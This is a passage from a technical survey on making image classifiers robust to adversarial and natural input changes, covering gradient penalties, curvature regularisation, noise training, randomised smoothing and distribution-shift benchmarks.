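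| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 2/255 | Robust accuracy, ε = 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
| Adversarial, ε = 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, ε = 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |

Finlay and Oberman put the gradient penalty about five percentage points behind adversarial training at 8/255, but that comparison is with a network adversarially trained for 2/255, which also has better clean accuracy. The network trained for 8/255 is almost 13 points ahead of the penalised one. Training with the penalty was faster, which made it feasible to train on ImageNet in about 33 hours with four graphics cards. The most robust ImageNet network had the right label among its top five predictions for 47% of images at 2/255, but for only 4% at 8/255.

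### The ImageNet result of 2024

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, returned to the plain ℓ1 penalty with a newer network, Swin-B. This is a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a set of patches, and it uses smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet, they trained for another 100 epochs with the penalty and compared it with three-step PGD training, using a leading recipe for the latter. Robust accuracy is under AutoAttack:

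| Training of Swin-B | Clean accuracy | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | Passes per batch | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 5 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial (three-step PGD) | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 8 | 2.94 |

At the standard budget of 4/255, the penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training and took 63% of the time per batch. Both methods reduced clean accuracy, to six to seven points below that of the naturally trained network. With a heavier penalty, robust accuracy rose to 52.48% and clean accuracy fell to about 76.2%. The gap in robust accuracy between the penalty and adversarial training is smaller at 1/255 and 2/255, but this comparison favours the penalty because the adversarially trained network was trained at 4/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz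 and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training with a smaller ε might widen the gap.

The method also worked on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A small residual network trained with the penalty had 77.74% clean accuracy and 39.60% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 69.81% and 42.05% for three-step PGD training. The PGD baseline is not especially strong, about two points below Gonçalves and colleagues' plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18.

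Single-step adversarial training takes even less compute, at four passes per batch. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried it on Swin-B with a random start, and it suffered catastrophic overfitting around epoch 43. By epoch 57, the network had 52% accuracy under the single-step attack but less than 10% under 100-step PGD. Training with the gradient penalty never collapsed this way, and its accuracy under ten-step PGD was 0.8 points higher than that of single-step training just before the collapse.

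Combining the methods helped only a little. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues fine-tuned the adversarially trained network for one epoch with the penalty applied at adversarial inputs, robust accuracy rose from 56.12% to 56.49%.

The direction of the gradient matters as well as its size. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained another Swin-B to align the gradients of its class scores with the edges in each image, without penalising their size. The model reached 35.02% robust accuracy, about 60% of what adversarial training achieved. *DeepDefense* (2025) instead aligns the gradient of the loss with the input, so perturbations at right angles to the input leave the loss unchanged, to a first approximation.

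The ImageNet result comes from one group, and only one architecture reached that level of accuracy. Evidence for related penalties is more limited. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) reports that penalising a norm of the network's Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input) improved both accuracy and robustness on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Its robustness figures come from FGSM and PGD, which are weaker tests than AutoAttack.

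### Why ReLU networks fail

To find out why earlier studies had been less successful, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues changed only the activation function. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and made copies in which GELU or SiLU, two smooth alternatives, replaced every ReLU. The swap reduced clean accuracy to zero, so they retrained for three epochs to recover it, and gave the ReLU version the same extra training. Each network then trained for 50 epochs with either the penalty or three-step PGD:

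| Activation function | Penalty: clean | Penalty: robust (4/255) | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: robust (4/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU added 23 points of robust accuracy with the penalty but only one with adversarial training. The ReLU network trained with the penalty also lost most of its clean accuracy, which shows that it could not fit the training objective at all.

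The explanation is the missing second derivative. A ReLU network's class scores are linear in the input within any region where no neuron switches on or off, so their gradient is constant there and jumps at the boundary. Gradient descent follows the slope of the penalty, which does not reflect these jumps. Adversarial training uses only first derivatives, so it largely avoids the problem.

Etmann had argued in 2019 that the jumps should matter little in practice, because averaging the penalty over a batch of examples smooths them out. His demonstration used a tiny network fitted to a sine curve. Finlay and Oberman also trained ReLU networks successfully, although they measured the loss at two separate points, which can detect a kink between them. The ResNet-50 test therefore shows only that double backpropagation failed with ReLU at the penalty strength that worked with smooth activations,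 not that gradient penalties never work with ReLU.

*Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) provides indirect support by studying a penalty on the gradient with respect to the weights rather than the inputs. Removing the second derivative from GELU made that penalty less effective, and adding an artificial second derivative to ReLU made it more effective.

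Besides smooth activations, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues needed an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, such as Adam, and a very low initial learning rate. Without them, performance dropped sharply even on smooth networks, which may be another reason why earlier attempts gave disappointing results.

### When the linear approximation breaks down

The penalty ignores curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. Adding the next term of the expansion gives

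L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · ∇ₓL(x) + ½ δᵀHδ

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. The gradient term grows in proportion to ε, and the curvature term in proportion to ε². Suppose that, along the attack direction, a step of 1/255 adds 0.1 to the loss through the gradient and 0.025 through curvature. At 8/255, the gradient adds 0.8 and curvature adds 1.6. A penalty on the gradient alone would then miss two thirds of the damage.

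Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, calculated how curvature reduces robustness. Let c be the increase in loss that causes a misclassification, g the ℓ2 norm of the gradient, and ν the largest curvature in any direction. Under the quadratic approximation, every successful perturbation has an ℓ2 length of at least

(g/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

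With g = c = 1, this distance is close to 1 when there is almost no curvature and 0.5 when ν = 4, even though the gradient at x is the same in both cases.

Measurements on Swin-B suggest that the gradient penalty is less effective than adversarial training away from clean images. At clean images, the penalised and adversarially trained networks had nearly identical average gradients and curvature. Further along the attack direction, the gradients, curvature and loss all grew faster in the penalised network.

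The obvious remedy is to penalise curvature too. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' method, CURE, computes the gradient at x and again a short distance away, and penalises the squared difference between the two:

‖∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)‖²

Here z is the direction of the gradient's sign. Checking every direction would be far too slow, but the loss tends to curve most along the gradient. *SORA* also distinguishes adversarial directions, where curvature is high, from random ones, which give only the average curvature. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned with CURE for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 reached 36.3% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training.

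Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, got better results by searching for the perturbation at which the linear approximation is most wrong. Their method, LLR, penalises both the error at that point and the change in loss that the gradient predicts there. Together, the largest error and the predicted change bound how much any allowed perturbation can change the loss. On ImageNet at 4/255, a ResNet-152 trained with LLR had 47.0% robust accuracy, against 39.7% with adversarial training, and training took 7 hours instead of 36. LLR avoids much of the attack's computation because it needed only two search steps per batch, where adversarial training used 30, but unlike a plain gradient penalty it still requires a search.

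At a much larger perturbation budget of 16/255, LLR and adversarial training both had only about 6% robust accuracy on ImageNet. Clean accuracy was 51.2% with LLR and 64.1% with adversarial training. Qin and colleagues point out that perturbations of this size are visible and seem to add parts of other objects to the image.

Other approaches control curvature across the whole network instead of around each example. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) penalises an upper bound on the network's curvature, which can also certify robustness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), which aims to make explanations robust, recommends smoother activation functions to reduce curvature with less computation than an explicit penalty requires.

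### Checking for gradient masking

A method that shrinks gradients raises the suspicion of gradient masking. Finlay and Oberman explain that a smaller gradient does not make the network more robust if the gap between the current loss and the loss at which the network errs shrinks with it. Dividing all the class scores by a large constant, for example, shrinks both the gradient and the gap.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues checked whether their penalised Swin-B seemed robust only because its gradients were of little use to attacks. They tested it with AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack, a method that doesn't use gradients. Doubling the number of steps in the other attacks raised the success rate by only 0.02 points, and adding attacks with different losses raised it by 0.08. They also tried adversarial examples made for the adversarially trained network, which might have worked better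 than direct attacks if the penalised network's gradients were misleading. The penalised network classified 63.59% of these examples correctly, compared with 54% under direct 100-step PGD. Finally, its accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the perturbation budget grew, as it should when an attack works properly.

Curvature penalties have passed similar checks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured 41.1% robust accuracy for a larger CURE network under 100-step PGD and 44.5% under an attack that doesn't use gradients. Qin and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10 networks they trained themselves, going from the weakest attack to the strongest lowered robust accuracy by about three percentage points for both CURE and LLR, but by about eight for adversarial training, from 56.76% to 48.79%. They suggest that standard adversarial training may cause some gradient masking.

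## What does adding noise during training achieve?

Adding random noise during training makes a network less sensitive to changes in its input. It adds almost no computation, whereas PGD training and gradient penalties both need extra passes through the network for every batch. On its own, noise protects much less against an attacker than adversarial training does. It is more useful if the network also classifies many noisy copies of each input at test time and outputs the most common class, because that prediction then comes with a proof of robustness.

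### Inputs, activations and weights

Engineers can add noise to a network's inputs, activations or weights. They usually draw the noise from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, with new values at every training step. The network is still trained to produce the original label.

The effect of noise depends on where it is added. In a linear model with score w·x and target t, suppose the loss is ½(w·x − t)². Noise ξ on the inputs changes the score by w·ξ, which has mean zero and variance σ²‖w‖₂². The expected loss therefore rises by exactly (σ²/2)‖w‖₂², so training favours smaller weights. Noise on the weights changes the score by an amount with variance σ²‖x‖₂². This doesn't depend on w, so it adds a constant to the loss and doesn't change the best weights. Weight noise does affect a deep network, because later layers can magnify or dampen the disturbance.

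Input noise does little to make a model sparse, because it penalises the squared ℓ2 norm of the weights, to which small weights contribute little. Setting the four small weights in (3, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) to zero reduces the squared ℓ2 norm only from 10 to 9. It reduces the ℓ1 norm, which adversarial training penalises under an ℓ∞ budget, from 5 to 3.

### Noise as a smoothness penalty

For a general loss, the second-order expansion used for attacks also describes small input noise, with ξ in place of δ. The gradient term, ξ · ∇ₓL(x), averages to zero because ξ has mean zero. The curvature term, ½ ξᵀHξ, is half the sum of Hᵢⱼξᵢξⱼ over all pairs of features. Since the noise on different features is independent, ξᵢξⱼ averages to zero when i ≠ j and to σ² when i = j. Only the diagonal of H survives:

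E[L(x + ξ)] ≈ L(x) + (σ²/2) · tr(H)

The trace, tr(H), adds up the curvature of the loss along every input feature. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that penalising it amounts to penalising the slope of the network's output. For squared error and a single output y,

tr(H) = Σᵢ (∂y/∂xᵢ)² + (y − t) · Σᵢ ∂²y/∂xᵢ²

The second-derivative term can be negative, so minimising this penalty directly could push the total down without limit. But the network that minimises the expected loss outputs the average target for each x, up to a correction of order σ². The factor y − t therefore averages to roughly zero, leaving only the squared first derivatives. Bishop obtained a similar result for cross-entropy. The argument assumes small noise, plenty of data and a network flexible enough to fit the average target.

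Training with small input noise therefore has nearly the same goal as double backpropagation, but uses only ordinary backpropagation. It can also work with ReLU, since noisy copies of an input land on both sides of a kink.

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, extended the analysis to noise in hidden layers. If layer k receives noise with standard deviation σₖ, the main part of the penalty is

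½ Σₖ σₖ² · tr(JₖᵀH_L Jₖ)

Jₖ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the activations of layer k, where layer 0 is the input. H_L contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Noise added early passes through every later layer, so the slope of a late layer appears in many terms of the sum. As a result, the penalty is strongest near the output.

Camuto and colleagues also trained networks on SVHN with this penalty in place of noise. Test loss changed similarly during training with both methods, which suggests that the penalty captures most of the noise's effect. When they fitted ReLU networks to a sum of sine waves, the networks trained with noise learned smoother functions, with less high-frequency detail.

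For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the diagonal entries of H_L are p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of each class. An entry is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Small noise therefore has little regularizing effect on examples that the network already classifies confidently, even if an adversarial example lies close by.

### Why random noise is a weak stand-in for an attacker

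In the earlier example, where the loss on a CIFAR image has a derivative of size 0.01 for every pixel value, an attacker with ε = 8/255 could raise the loss by about 0.96. Gaussian noise with σ = 8/255 changes the loss by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.017, which is about 55 times smaller than the attacker's increase. The attacker gives all 3,072 contributions the same sign, whereas random contributions mostly cancel. The ratio is the square root of the number of pixel values, so it rises to 388 for a 224 × 224 RGB image from ImageNet.

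Curvature widens the gap. If the loss curves in only one of 3,072 directions, random noise raises it on average by 1/3,072 as much as an attacker's step of the same length in that direction. A network can therefore do well on noisy images and still have adversarial examples nearby. Training for the average case is better suited to disturbances that nobody chooses, such as sensor noise.

### Defences that stay random at test time

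Some defences keep adding noise after training, so that an attacker cannot know exactly which function will process the input. In *Parametric Noise Injection*, Rakin, He and Fan (2018) added Gaussian noise to the weights or activations of each layer, with a strength learned during training. They combined this with adversarial training and reported better robustness to several white-box and black-box attacks. Because the method includes adversarial training, these results do not show that noise alone improves robustness.

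Randomness can also cause gradient masking. The gradient for one draw of the noise points partly in a random direction, and the network will use a different draw when it classifies the perturbed image, so an ordinary attack is much less effective. An attacker can overcome this by averaging the gradient over many draws at each step. With 100 draws, the random part shrinks to a tenth, and the attack follows the gradient of the expected loss more closely. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used this approach in 2018 to break randomised defences that had seemed robust.

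*Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) tested parametric noise injection and a related defence against PGD and another attack, both adapted to the defences. It also found that, in one network, adding noise with σ = 0.02 at test time reduced accuracy on clean images to chance. Training with noise restored that accuracy, and raising σ to 0.07 made the network more robust but less accurate on clean images.

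### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing replaces the single noisy prediction with a vote over many. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g. For an input x, g returns the class that f is most likely to give when x receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. To certify a prediction:

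1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and note the most common class.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often that class appears.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound p on the class's true probability, valid with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above ½, return the class with the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16, so no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below 1.16 can change the smoothed classifier's prediction.

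The proof considers the worst base classifier consistent with p. For a given perturbation δ, this turns out to be a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. Noise around x falls on the correct side with probability p, so the boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p). Moving x towards it by ‖δ‖₂ lowers the probability of the correct class to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

In the example, a perturbation of length 1 lowers the class's share of the vote from 99% to 63%, so the class still wins. At length 1.16, its share falls to 50%. Every other base classifier with the same p does at least as well, so the proof needs no assumptions about the network. The base classifier can therefore be large, sparse or monotone, and averaging a monotone score over noise gives a monotone average.

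The formula also shows why training with faint noise achieves so little. With σ = 8/255, even 99% accuracy on noisy copies of an image guarantees a radius of only 0.07. A useful certificate needs noise much larger than the perturbations it covers. At σ = 0.5, for example, the noise on an ImageNet image has a typical ℓ2 length of 194.

Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on images with this much noise because ordinary training doesn't include such images. Certified accuracy is the share of test images classified correctly with at least the stated radius. On ImageNet, it was 49% at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3. Clean accuracy was also lower at the larger radius, 44% compared with 67%, because a larger radius needs more noise.

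Sampling also limits the radius, because the confidence bound caps R at about 3.8σ even if all 100,000 copies get the same class. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for 50,000 images at over 1,500 GPU-hours. A prediction without a certificate needs only about 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds, but with that few copies the classifier abstained on 12% of images. An attacker may be able to make it abstain more often by perturbing an image until the two leading classes are nearly tied.

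### The weakness against ℓ∞ attacks

Changing each of d input values by ε produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε√d. A guarantee within ℓ2 radius R therefore covers ℓ∞ perturbations only up to R/√d per value. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is 55.4, so a radius of 0.5 covers changes of about 2.3/255 per value. For a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, the same radius covers only 0.33/255.

Cohen and colleagues showed that, if p is all one knows about the base classifier, the set of perturbations that Gaussian smoothing can certify is exactly an ℓ2 ball, so a better proof using the same information could not certify more. Other noise distributions suit other norms. For example, researchers use Laplace and uniform noise to certify ℓ1 perturbations.

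An ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of at least 1.74 to cover the standard CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) certified 8.83% of test images at radius 1.75, far below the 75.28% robust accuracy of the best adversarially trained model. Attacks overestimate robustness and certificates underestimate it, so much of the gap may come from the proof rather than from real adversarial examples.

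### Removing the noise first

Heavy noise makes inputs hard to classify. Denoised smoothing therefore passes each noisy copy of the input through a denoiser before giving it to an ordinary classifier. The certificate still holds because the denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier.

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) use a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove Gaussian noise of many strengths. They choose the diffusion step whose noise level matches σ, rescale the noisy image to match, and run the model once to estimate the clean image. An off-the-shelf classifier then labels this estimate. On ImageNet, this gave 71.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 with 82.8% clean accuracy, although neither network was trained for robustness. The classifier alone had 88.6% clean accuracy.

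Running the full diffusion process, which removes noise over many steps, worked less well than a single pass. Each step adds fresh noise, and the model fills in sharp details that were not in the original picture. A deterministic version, which adds no fresh noise, did better than a single pass on CIFAR-10 but needed 35 runs of the diffusion model for each noisy copy. Even with one run per copy, Carlini and colleagues processed 825 CIFAR images per second, so 100,000 copies of one image take about two minutes.

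Worst-case training can also improve smoothing. In a comparison that Carlini and colleagues compiled, training the base classifier on adversarial examples made against the smoothed classifier raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 from 43% to 57.6%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 75%.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, apply a similar search to denoised smoothing. They adjust the noise to make the denoised image as misleading as possible, then fine-tune the classifier on the result. Sun and colleagues instead use a second smoothed network to choose the noise level for each image, and certify that choice too.

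The ImageNet results below show certified accuracy at each ℓ2 radius, with the same model's clean accuracy in parentheses:

| Method | Noisy copies per image | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 100,000 | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 19% (57%) | 12% (44%) |
| Carlini and colleagues | 10,000 | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 29.5% (60.0%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |
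| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 10,000 | 74% (79%) | 64% (79%) | 40% (68%) | 29% (68%) |
| Sun and colleagues | 10,000 | 60.6% (74.0%) | 48.0% (74.0%) | 17.0% (74.0%) | – |

Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest certified accuracy, but they tested only 100 ImageNet images, so the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. In their comparison, Carlini and colleagues' method with ordinary fine-tuning reached 68% at radius 0.5 and 22% at radius 3, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

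The figures from Sun and colleagues come from one model, while the other rows use the best noise level for each radius. Even so, in their tests a denoised classifier with σ fixed at 0.5 did better than their method at every radius up to 1.5, but it certified nothing at radius 2, where their method certified 17%. On CIFAR-10, choosing the noise level raised certification time from 14.07 to 22.58 seconds per image.

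Many papers summarise such results as an average certified radius, which can mislead. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved that a trivial classifier can make this average arbitrarily large. The radius grows without limit as p approaches 1, so a few very easy images can dominate the average. They also found that training methods that raised the average made networks less robust on hard images.

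### Cheaper certificates

Denoising can make certification extremely slow. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) measured DensePure, which denoises in several steps, taking 52 minutes to certify one ImageNet image. They trained a single network to handle noisy images without a separate denoiser. They report certified accuracy on ImageNet 5.3% higher on average than that of diffusion-based smoothing, with 1/85 of the computation at inference. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) uses a local linear approximation of the network to calculate how noise affects the network's output, and reports certification nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing.

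*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead certifies robustness without sampling. It builds a network whose Lipschitz constant under ℓ2 is at most 1, mainly by using weight matrices that preserve the length of their input. The certified radius then follows from the gaps between the class scores, and it is certain rather than 99.9% likely. The design was scaled to between one and two billion weights and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks. However, it restricts the architecture. Hu and colleagues had to leave out attention, the central operation in transformers, because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control.

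## Do these methods help when the data change without an attacker?

Most changes in a deployed network's inputs are not caused by an attacker. For example, fog may obscure a camera's view, or a hospital may replace its scanner. In experiments, adversarial training and training with noise improve performance under some distribution shifts and reduce it under others. Robust training might help because it makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. But features that an attacker can easily alter may remain useful under other kinds of change, as *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) points out.

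### Three kinds of shift

Common corruptions degrade an image without changing what it shows. The standard tests, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, apply 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion to ordinary test images, each at five levels of severity.

Natural shifts come from collecting new data. CIFAR-10.1 is a second, independently collected test set for the CIFAR-10 classes. ObjectNet contains photographs workers took of household objects in their own homes, from varied angles.

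Other shifts break a spurious correlation, in which an irrelevant feature happens to predict the label in the training data. In Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, 95% of the training images show waterbirds over water or landbirds over land. A network can classify nearly all of them from the background but then misclassify a duck in a forest. The three kinds of shift overlap, since a new place usually has new backgrounds.

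### Corruptions and the frequency account

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained the same architecture in several ways and tested each resulting network on CIFAR-10-C. They trained one network on images with Gaussian noise of random strength, up to σ = 0.1. They trained another with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, but removed its brightness and contrast changes because the benchmark contains them.

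| Training | Clean accuracy | Average over 15 corruptions | Shot noise | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 77.3% | 67.7% | 56.8% | 90.0% | 82.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.7% | 82.9% | 92.3% | 80.5% | 71.9% | 57.0% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 81.0% | 82.8% | 80.2% | 72.6% | 77.0% |
| AutoAugment | 96.9% | 86.1% | 78.3% | 76.2% | 94.6% | 95.3% |

Training with noise and adversarial training both raise average accuracy across the 15 corruptions, but three of those corruptions are themselves noise. Over the other twelve, average accuracy is 80.6% for ordinary training, 81.4% for training with noise and 81.7% for adversarial training. The differences are small because large losses on fog and contrast offset much of the large gains on some blurs.

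The comparison also depends on the choice of average. A common alternative, the mean corruption error, divides a network's error on each corruption by that of the ordinary network, then averages the ratios. By this measure, adversarial training is 8% worse than ordinary training. It cuts the error on impulse noise from 46% to 31% but raises the error on brightened images from 5% to 13%, which is a much larger change as a ratio.

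Yin and colleagues explain the pattern through frequency. Any image is a sum of waves, in which low frequencies carry broad shapes and overall brightness, and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. Natural images have most of their energy in the low frequencies, while Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly, so noise obscures fine detail first. A network trained on noisy images learns to rely less on high frequencies and more on low ones. This helps against noise and blur, which mostly affect high frequencies, but reduces robustness to fog and contrast changes, which mostly affect low ones.

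To test this, they added noise of a fixed ℓ2 length at one frequency at a time. The ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The other two networks were far less sensitive to high frequencies and somewhat more sensitive to the lowest. When the noise was confined to a narrow band of low frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the other two. Removing high frequencies from images before giving them to an ordinary network had a similar effect, improving accuracy on noise and blur but reducing it on fog and contrast.

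This account works less well for low-frequency corruptions such as fog. If a network learns to ignore the frequencies where its training noise lies, training on noise with the same frequency profile as fog should protect it against fog. When Yin and colleagues tried this, accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can't perform well if it ignores low frequencies, because most of the information in natural images is there.

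Filtering out fine detail would not necessarily stop an attacker, because attacks on the adversarially trained network moved towards lower frequencies. High frequencies also carry useful information, and *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) notes that discarding them considerably reduces accuracy on clean images.

The trade-off also appeared on ImageNet. Training a ResNet-50 with noise raised its average accuracy over twelve corruptions from 50.9% to 57.4% but lowered its accuracy on fog from 57.2% to 47.4%. Yin and colleagues did not test gradient penalties, which are nearly equivalent to adversarial training for small perturbations. They may well have the same strengths and weaknesses, but that is a guess.

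Engineers who know which corruption to expect can train for it directly. *From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) used a learned model of weather to generate realistic snow and rain on pictures of traffic signs. Training on these images gave better results than ordinary training, adversarial training and AugMix, a general augmentation method. Searching for the most damaging simulated weather gave the highest accuracy, but random simulated weather did about as well with less computation. This approach needs a good model of the corruption, which is hard to build for changes that nobody foresaw.

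### Robust networks on new data

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made a much larger comparison in *OODRobustBench*, testing 706 robust models on 23 shifts: the 15 common corruptions and four natural shifts each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They measured accuracy on the shifted images and robust accuracy when an attacker perturbs those images further. The attack, MM5, gives results similar to AutoAttack but runs about 32 times faster.

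On average, robust accuracy dropped by 18 percentage points for CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ attacks, 20 for CIFAR-10 models under ℓ2 attacks and 27 for ImageNet models under ℓ∞ attacks. Fog and contrast were again among the worst cases on CIFAR-10, with drops of 30 and 32 points. The table compares three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with two from RobustBench's leaderboard for common corruptions, CARD-Deck and PLAT:

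| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under shift | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust model tested | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 66.5% | 52.6% | 31.6% |
| Single-step training (Wong and colleagues) | 83.3% | 64.9% | 43.3% | 25.3% |
| CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| PLAT | 94.7% | 80.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

CARD-Deck and PLAT are the most accurate on shifted images but have almost no resistance to attack, so good results on corruptions are not evidence of adversarial robustness. Combining the two goals isn't straightforward. Li and colleagues tested one method that trains against several attacks and adds a technique for generalising to new data. Under shift, it was less accurate and less resistant to attack than plain adversarial training.

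Li and colleagues also warn of diminishing returns, because robust accuracy falls furthest under shift in the most robust models. In the table, the best model loses 26 percentage points and the single-step model loses 18. But the best model started much higher and keeps 63% of its robust accuracy, compared with 58% for the single-step model. The warning therefore depends on measuring the loss in points rather than as a proportion of the starting accuracy.

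For most shifts, robust accuracy on the shifted test set rises almost linearly with robust accuracy on the original one. Extending these linear trends to a model with perfect robust accuracy on the original data gives a ceiling on robust accuracy under shift of 66% for CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks, and 43% for ImageNet. On ImageNet, a ten-point gain in robust accuracy on the original test set comes with a gain of only about one point under fog. The ceilings are extrapolated far beyond any existing model, but the slopes fairly describe the methods that Li and colleagues tested.

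*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) proposes SAFT, which adversarially fine-tunes large pretrained networks by updating only a sparse selection of weights. On three of five benchmarks of corruptions and natural shifts, SAFT lost a smaller share of its clean accuracy than full adversarial training did. It also had the highest accuracy under 20-step PGD on every kind of shift, although PGD is a weaker test than AutoAttack. Only the updates are sparse, so the resulting network can still be dense.

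### Can adversarial training increase reliance on spurious features?

A network that depends on backgrounds seems fragile, so one might expect adversarial training to discourage it. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that it can do the opposite. They start with linear regression on Gaussian data. Core features determine the target, and spurious features are merely correlated with the core ones. For a predictor with weights θ, they proved that the expected adversarial loss is

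(1 − 2/π) · σ² + (√(2/π) · σ + ε‖θ‖)²

where σ² is the ordinary mean squared error and ‖θ‖ is the dual norm of the weights. Training can therefore accept a larger ordinary error in return for a smaller dual norm, and spurious features offer a way to get one.

Suppose a spurious feature always equals the core feature in the training data. A model can put a weight of 3 on the core feature or 1.5 on each, and its predictions will be identical. The norms are not:

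| Weights (core, spurious) | ℓ∞ attack (ℓ1 norm) | ℓ2 attack (ℓ2 norm) | ℓ1 attack (ℓ∞ norm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3 | 2.12 | 1.5 |

Training against ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks favours the second model, because that model forces the attacker to divide a limited budget between two features. An ℓ∞ attacker can change both features fully, so sharing the weight between them brings no benefit. If the correlation later reverses, so that the spurious feature becomes the negative of the core one, the second model predicts zero for every input, while the first is unaffected.

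The result for ℓ∞ attacks changes when the features have different scales. If the spurious feature is always three times the core feature, a weight of 1 on the spurious feature gives the same predictions as a weight of 3 on the core feature, with a smaller ℓ1 norm. Training against ℓ∞ attacks then favours the spurious feature, because a perturbation of fixed size changes the prediction less.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets on ImageNet, ten trained against ℓ2 attacks and ten against ℓ∞ attacks. On ImageNet-C, which preserves the link between objects and backgrounds, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to ordinary ImageNet accuracy. On ObjectNet, which breaks that link, it fell by more. This fits the theory, but ObjectNet also changes viewpoint and rotation, so backgrounds may not fully explain the larger drop.

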